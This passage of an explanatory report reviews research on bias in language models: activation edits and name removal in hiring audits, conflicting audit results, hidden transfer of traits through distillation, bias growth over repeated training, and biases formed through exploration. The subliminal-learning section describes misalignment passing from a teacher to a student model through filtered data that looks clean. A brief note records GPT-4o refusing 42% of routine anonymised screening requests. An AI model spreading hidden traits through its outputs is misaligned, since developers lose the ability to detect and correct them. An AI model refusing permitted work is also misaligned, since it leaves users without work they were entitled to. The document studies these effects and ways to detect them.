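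The researchers tested the edit on four open models. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including in the college test. The directions came from invented scenarios that did not use the college cue, so the small remaining gap in that test suggests that race explained much of the original one. The table also shows possible side effects on interview rates, measured with the realistic prompt, and on scores in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

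| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | Interview rate, before | Interview rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General ability fell negligibly in the first two models and noticeably in Gemma-3 12B, by 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't easily explain the 13.5-point rise in the last row. If two equal-sized groups start 12 points apart and both end up between their old rates, the overall rate moves by at most 6 points. Even with 12-point gaps for both race and gender, it could move by only about 12. The edit probably made this model more lenient towards everybody, and an employer with a fixed number of interviews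 would have to correct for that.

These are still the best results for any remedy in this section, because the same edit worked across several prompts where the instructions had failed. Such edits may not always transfer so well. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models. It roughly halved the bias and worked poorly on differently worded prompts.

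The experiment covered two racial groups and two genders. To find a direction, a developer must already know which attribute to look for and have examples that differ in it, so the method would not discover a bias against, say, older applicants. The developer also needs access to the model's internals, so an employer that sends résumés to a commercial model over the internet can't edit its activations. For the same reason, the researchers could not test the edit on the three commercial models that had shown a bias. An MMLU score also doesn't measure whether the edited model still picks the best applicants. That would require a separate measure of how well applicants perform, and the prompts did not include detailed job descriptions.

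### When removing the name is enough

Employers without that access can still remove names from résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared removing names with giving the models an instruction. Their test was set in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions, so they converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format. They paired each résumé with 12 male and 12 female names, and five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10.

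Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on average. An instruction to disregard the name and gender lowered this gap only to 0.137, a change that could easily be due to chance. Removing the name almost eliminated the gap, reducing it by 0.135 from 0.139. The figures for removing the name exclude GPT-4o, which refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

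The result was almost inevitable, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Once the filter removed it, the two prompts were identical, and any remaining difference in the results was noise. The experiment therefore shows that the filter found every name and that these models had been responding to names, but not that anonymising would be enough for real applicants, whose résumés differ in other ways.

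Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied the clues to ethnicity and gender that remain in anonymised résumés. They took 100 résumés without names, for jobs in Singapore, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of four ethnic groups and of either men or women. For example, one version might mention Tamil and classical Indian dance, and another Mandarin and a robotics club. They kept the job-related content the same.

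Language models could identify the intended groups almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.93–1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91–0.98 for gender. F1 reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 when there are neither. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. Across 18 models, the hiring decisions favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce disparities and made some larger.

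The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés would usually be harder to classify. But even an uncommon cue can leave a gap between groups. Suppose that 30% of Black applicants and no White applicants mention a historically Black college, and that mentioning one raises the chance of an interview by 7 points. Deleting every name would still leave an average gap of 2.1 points.

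Anonymising is therefore enough if the rest of the résumé doesn't differ between the groups, or if the model doesn't respond to any differences. An employer could delete hobbies without losing much useful information. Languages and colleges are harder to delete because they can be real qualifications. Tan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by excluding jobs that required a particular language.

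If a language model wrote the résumé, it might also reveal the applicant's gender after the name is deleted, since the model could have chosen different words for a woman than for a man. Leininger and Veit (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, designed a test for this in which models write résumés from identical German job profiles under different names.

### Why the audits disagree

Most of these experiments found an advantage for women, but *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men in salary estimates. Five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did this twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0–2.8% higher for the male versions.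 The expert role did not consistently narrow the gap.

The male and female versions differed in names, pronouns and stereotypical wording. For example, a man might be a "technical" professional and a woman an "understanding" one. To separate the effect of names from that of wording, the researchers took 300 résumés and combined each kind of name with each kind of wording. The table shows how much each change raised the estimate in the ordinary recruiter's role, for the four models still available.

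| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

Deleting names, titles and pronouns would remove only the effect in the first column. For GPT-4o-mini, it would not have narrowed the gap. However, part of the wording effect may not be bias. The phrases for men included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", and a model may estimate a higher salary for a committee chair because the position is more senior.

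Keita and colleagues point out that their results need not contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, because estimating a salary is a different task from choosing whom to interview. They did not test this explanation, but an experiment with older models supports it. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, separate questions about hiring and pay for the same résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with an identical résumé, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini suggested lower pay for women on average. Adding a commitment to diversity and fairness to the prompt, or asking for reasons, did not consistently reduce either gap. Asking for reasons also made the models less likely to hire candidates of either gender.

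The models and résumés were the same, so the task must have reversed the direction. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that a model may overcompensate when a question seems likely to expose a bias. That could explain the difference if models treat salary questions as less likely to expose one than hiring questions, but nobody has shown that this happens.

The age of the model may matter too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White applicants for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black applicants by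 0.61 points, and its GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

For comparison, a large field experiment with human recruiters found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White applicants within the same employer. Most of the models' gaps are smaller, but an employer that screens every applicant with one model would apply the same preference to all of them.

One model from 2023 is weak evidence about a generation of models, especially since other studies of GPT-3.5 disagree. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas Hoffstedde and colleagues report that the earlier JobFair study found it biased against men in health care, finance and construction. The two studies used different résumés and asked for different judgments, so the model's age can't be the only explanation.

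The job advertisement can also change how models rate candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates whose gender or race was stated in the prompt. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. The job titles also changed, for example from sales strategist to patient care coordinator, so stereotypes about occupations may explain some of the shift. In the tests for racial bias, the titles stayed the same, and advertisements that stressed "cultural fit" and a "polished" style lowered the scores of non-White candidates.

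An audit of one model with one prompt is therefore poor evidence about another system. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. A finding that most recent language models favour women and Black applicants in simulated decisions doesn't show how Workday's software treated applicants.

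### Why one correction cannot serve all

A correction that always shifts results in the same direction can easily make bias worse. Suppose an employer finds that its model favours women in interview decisions, so it lowers every woman's score. Applying the same adjustment to the model's salary estimates would widen a gap that already disadvantages women.

Groups can also need opposite corrections within the same task. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models that the researchers could compare before and after post-training, this training made the advantages for women and Black candidates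 about five times as large and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled candidates.

One cause may be the post-training data. In the safety data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, 4.6% of the examples mentioned disability, 5.8% mentioned gender and 5.1% mentioned race. The difference was larger in text that supported a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This evidence comes from one family of models, and the researchers did not test whether adding examples about disability would shrink the penalty.

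Models without post-training showed smaller demographic effects, but they also barely responded to candidates' qualifications, which makes them useless for hiring.

Affine concept editing avoids part of this difficulty, because moving every applicant's activations to the midpoint doesn't require knowing which group the model favours. In principle, the same edit could remove both an advantage for women in interviews and a disadvantage for them in pay, although Karvonen and Marks tested only interview decisions. It would not remove the effect of a phrase like "senior manager" unless the phrase changed the activations along the gender direction.

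Disability would need its own direction and examples. As with the hijab, identical treatment is not always the goal. Wang and colleagues note that American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled people. An edit that removed information about disability might stop a model from penalising a candidate for using a wheelchair, but it might also stop the model from recognising that the candidate needs an accessible interview room.

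## Data that look clean: traits passed between models and biases formed from experience

A model could still end up biased even if its developer found and deleted every biased sentence before training. In some experiments, a model acquires a trait from another model's output, even though that output never mentions the trait. In others, a model forms a bias later, from the results of its own decisions.

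### Owls in the numbers

Developers often train a new model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the *teacher*. This is called *distillation*, and developers usually filter the teacher's outputs first. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether filtering keeps the teacher's traits out of the student:

1. Give a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
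2. Have the teacher write number sequences such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Delete any output that doesn't fit a strict number format.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining sequences. This is the student.
5. Ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The study appeared in Nature in April 2026. According to the journal's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code.

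More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. Students of a *misaligned* teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, became misaligned after training on its number sequences, even when the sequences contained no numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened when students trained on the teacher's written reasoning on maths problems, although the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no visible misalignment.

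Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably detect the traits in the data. Students built on a different model from the teacher usually didn't learn the traits either. For example, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano learned a preference from numbers that GPT-4.1 nano had generated, but Qwen2.5 did not. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception and learned preferences from each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved model. Unrelated models should also have learned the preference for owls if the numbers had some general connection with owls.

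### Why unrelated data can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. The argument is short for squared error. Write d for the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. The two models' answers to an input then differ by about J d, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects the answer. A step of size η towards the teacher's answer changes the student's weights by η Jᵀ J d. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

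d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η ‖J d‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the input was.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, a and b, both 0. The model's answer to question A is a, and its answer to question B is a + b. Training on question A raises the teacher's a to 3, so its answer to B also becomes 3. The student then trains only on that answer to B. A step of size 0.1 raises both of the student's weights by 0.3, so its answer to A rises from 0 to 0.3, although A was never in its training data.

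A student that starts with a at 0 and b at 5 answers 5 to question B, which is too high. The same step lowers both weights by 0.2, which moves the student's answer to A away from the teacher's.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step from the shared weights, although the paper found that the alignment continued in a small network trained on handwritten digits. The theorem also doesn't determine how far the student moves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three open models and found no transfer when training adjusted all the weights. The preference transferred when low-rank training, which restricts the changes to a few directions, was combined with an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about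 as well without passing on the preference. The theorem therefore explains why transfer is possible, but developers can't use it to predict when the effect will be large.

### Paraphrases and stereotypes

Number sequences are unusual training data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used ordinary sentences instead in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A teacher model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences many times, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Some of the sentences had nothing to do with animals. Others described the preferred animal negatively, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies.

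The table shows how much more often students chose the animal than students of a teacher with no favourite did.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences (points) | Sentences insulting the animal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| owl | +3.6 (not significant) | – |
| elephant | +2.6 | – |
| wolf | +2.1 | – |

The insults made little difference for dolphins and eagles. A filter for removing praise of dolphins would have had nothing to delete, and adding criticism of dolphins would not have cancelled the preference. But only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and the study tested only one model, GPT-4.1 nano.

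A favourite animal is also much simpler than a social stereotype. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments covered only simple preferences and misaligned behaviour. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on social bias, covering stereotypes about race, gender, religion and poverty. After three open models were fine-tuned on filtered stories from a biased teacher, their bias scores rose by an average of 16 to 25 points on a scale that reaches 100.

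These figures probably overstate the effect. Each is the highest value reached during training, and compares the students with the original models, not with students of an unbiased teacher. The score also rises when a model gets worse at recognising that a question can't be answered from the information given, and fine-tuning alone might cause that. Social bias can probably pass between models this way, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

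### Training on model-made text repeatedly

Model-generated text can also strengthen a bias that was visible from the start. Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, and developers train new models on that text. According to *Data Feedback Loops*, how much a bias grows in this cycle depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

In the earlier example, 90% of the nurses in a text are "she". A model that writes "she" for 90% of nurses leaves the proportion unchanged for the next model. But developers often lower the *temperature*, a setting that makes likely words even likelier when it is below 1. At temperature T, odds of 9 to 1 become 9^(1/T) to 1, so a temperature of 0.9 raises the share of "she" to 92%. After five rounds at this temperature, the share reaches about 98% if each new model learns the proportion in the previous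 model's text exactly. The image model that identified too few male cooks exaggerated its data in a similar way.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) had already linked this kind of training to growing bias in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested the link in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, using a small language model and 27,752 biographies from Bias in Bios, the collection used in the erasure experiments. They trained the model on the human-written biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. The model either continued the openings of real biographies or wrote new ones after seeing three examples. In some runs, training continued from the previous round's model. In others, it started afresh each round on text written by the previous model.

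The gap below combines the differences between how often the model recognised men's and women's professions. Guessing on the MMLU exam gives 25%.

| Training | Gap, highest in any round | Gap, after round five | MMLU, after round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| human biographies only, before the first round | – | 13.2 | 42.1% (before round one) |
| continued openings, same model | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
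| new biographies, same model | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| continued openings, fresh start | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| new biographies, fresh start | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

The gap widened in all four cases. In the third row, it later narrowed almost to its starting size, but by then the model was doing no better than guessing on the exam, so the narrowing doesn't indicate a recovery.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness declines before the usual warning signs appear. Their best evidence comes from the first round of continued openings, when the gap rose to 15.8 while the exam score barely changed. They also report that the model became better at predicting text, but they measured this on each round's own training data, and model-made biographies may be easier to predict. The experiment covers only gender and a model with half a billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

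### Checking the source of the data

If inspecting the text isn't enough, a developer can look at where it came from. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits, though their experiment included neither measure.

A record of origins would at least show when teacher and student share starting weights, which is when hidden transfer is most reliable. The developer could then use an unrelated teacher, although Gisler and colleagues cite a study in which preferences passed between different models through ordinary language and some associations with the trait survived the filter. The record should also include models that only select data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a biased teacher only scores existing examples, and the student trains on the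 ones that agree best with the teacher.

Testing the teacher works only if someone chooses the right test. A teacher that praises African Americans when asked about them, but associates their dialect with laziness, would pass a test that used only direct questions. The student also needs its own test. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) compared eight debiasing methods and found that students often relied more on misleading correlations than their teachers did.

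Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. They use one teacher model to write datasets for several tasks, fine-tune the same original model separately on each dataset, and compare the resulting changes in weights. A hidden trait should change the weights by about the same amount every time, whereas the change from learning a skill should vary with the task. They therefore look for directions with a large average change and a small variance across tasks.

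Suppose three datasets change the weights by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along a trait direction. The average change is six times as large for the skill. Dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives about 0.56 for the skill and 150 for the trait, so the trait stands out. The developer can then exaggerate the trait direction to see how the model's behaviour changes, and remove it if necessary.

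In tests on animal preferences, this method identified and suppressed the trait with almost no effect on task performance. A social stereotype could be harder to separate, because the method assumes that the trait is unrelated to the skills. The method also finds only what the teacher adds. If the teacher and student both learned to associate nurses with women in pretraining, imitating the teacher would not change the student's weights in that direction.

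### Four groups with equal ability

A model can also develop a bias that neither its training data nor a teacher supplied. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model advises the mayor of an invented city. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model chooses an applicant and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Each successful hire earns a point.

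The 20 possible jobs fall into four classes, by how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors are high on both, for example, and janitors low on both. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

The researchers measured how strongly each group ended up in particular classes. If p is the share of a group's jobs that fall in a class, the group's score is

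2 + sum of p log₂ p over the four classes

A group spread evenly over the classes scores 0, and a group confined to one class scores 2. A group with eight jobs in one class and two in another scores 1.28. The *stratification index* is the average score over groups and repeated games.

| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| random assignment | 0.25 |
| people | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B with written reasoning, the lowest of the leading models | 0.89 |
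| average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3, the highest | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because 40 hires rarely spread out perfectly evenly. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than older and smaller ones from the same family, although they usually do better on standard bias tests. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The invented names don't explain most of the sorting, because the same group usually ended up in different jobs from one game to the next. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent when it answered without written reasoning, so the names or the order of the applicants may have influenced its choices in that case.

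### Too little exploration

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had proposed an explanation for how people can form false stereotypes in this way. Someone making repeated choices can *exploit* an option that has worked or *explore* one that might work better. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, hiring another Tufa looks sensible, but the employer learns nothing about how an Aima would have done.

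Each class of job comes up about ten times in a game. A simple decision-maker who changes groups only after a failure would fill all ten vacancies from the first group if the first nine hires succeeded, which has a 39% chance (0.9⁹). The records would contain only accurate results and no prejudiced statements, yet they would seem to support a preference for that group. Oakland's police records of drug crime were misleading for a similar reason.

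The model loses no points by sorting the groups in this game, because everyone is equally likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which each group was best at one class of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. Afterwards, two models identified the best group about 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and doubling the number of rounds didn't help. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, because even 80 rounds, spread evenly, would give only five hires per group in each class, too few to tell 75% from 90% reliably.

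The game also gives the model only a group name. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. A real application contains far more information, so the original game's figures probably exaggerate how strongly a model would sort real applicants by group.

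### Rewarding exploration

Asking for written reasoning reduced the sorting only slightly, and raising the temperature had little effect on most models. Asking the model to be fair sometimes helped. Lowering everyone's chance of success to 10% increased exploration because most first choices failed, but an employer can't make jobs harder for that purpose.

The most effective remedy changed what the model earned. Wu and colleagues added a bonus to each hire of

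1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of job)

Ten hires from one group earn a total bonus of about 2.9, while ten hires spread as evenly as possible across the four groups earn about 6.7. With this bonus, almost every model sorted the groups less than random assignment would, but Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased.

The bonus directly rewards an even spread, so the low scores don't show that the models learned the groups were equal. It can also lower the number of successful hires if the groups differ in something relevant, such as education. A bonus for trying options with few past results would reward learning more directly, but the study did not test one. Either kind of bonus requires someone to decide in advance which groups to count. If a model formed a bias against graduates of a particular college, it would get no bonus for trying them again unless the employer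 had included them as a group.
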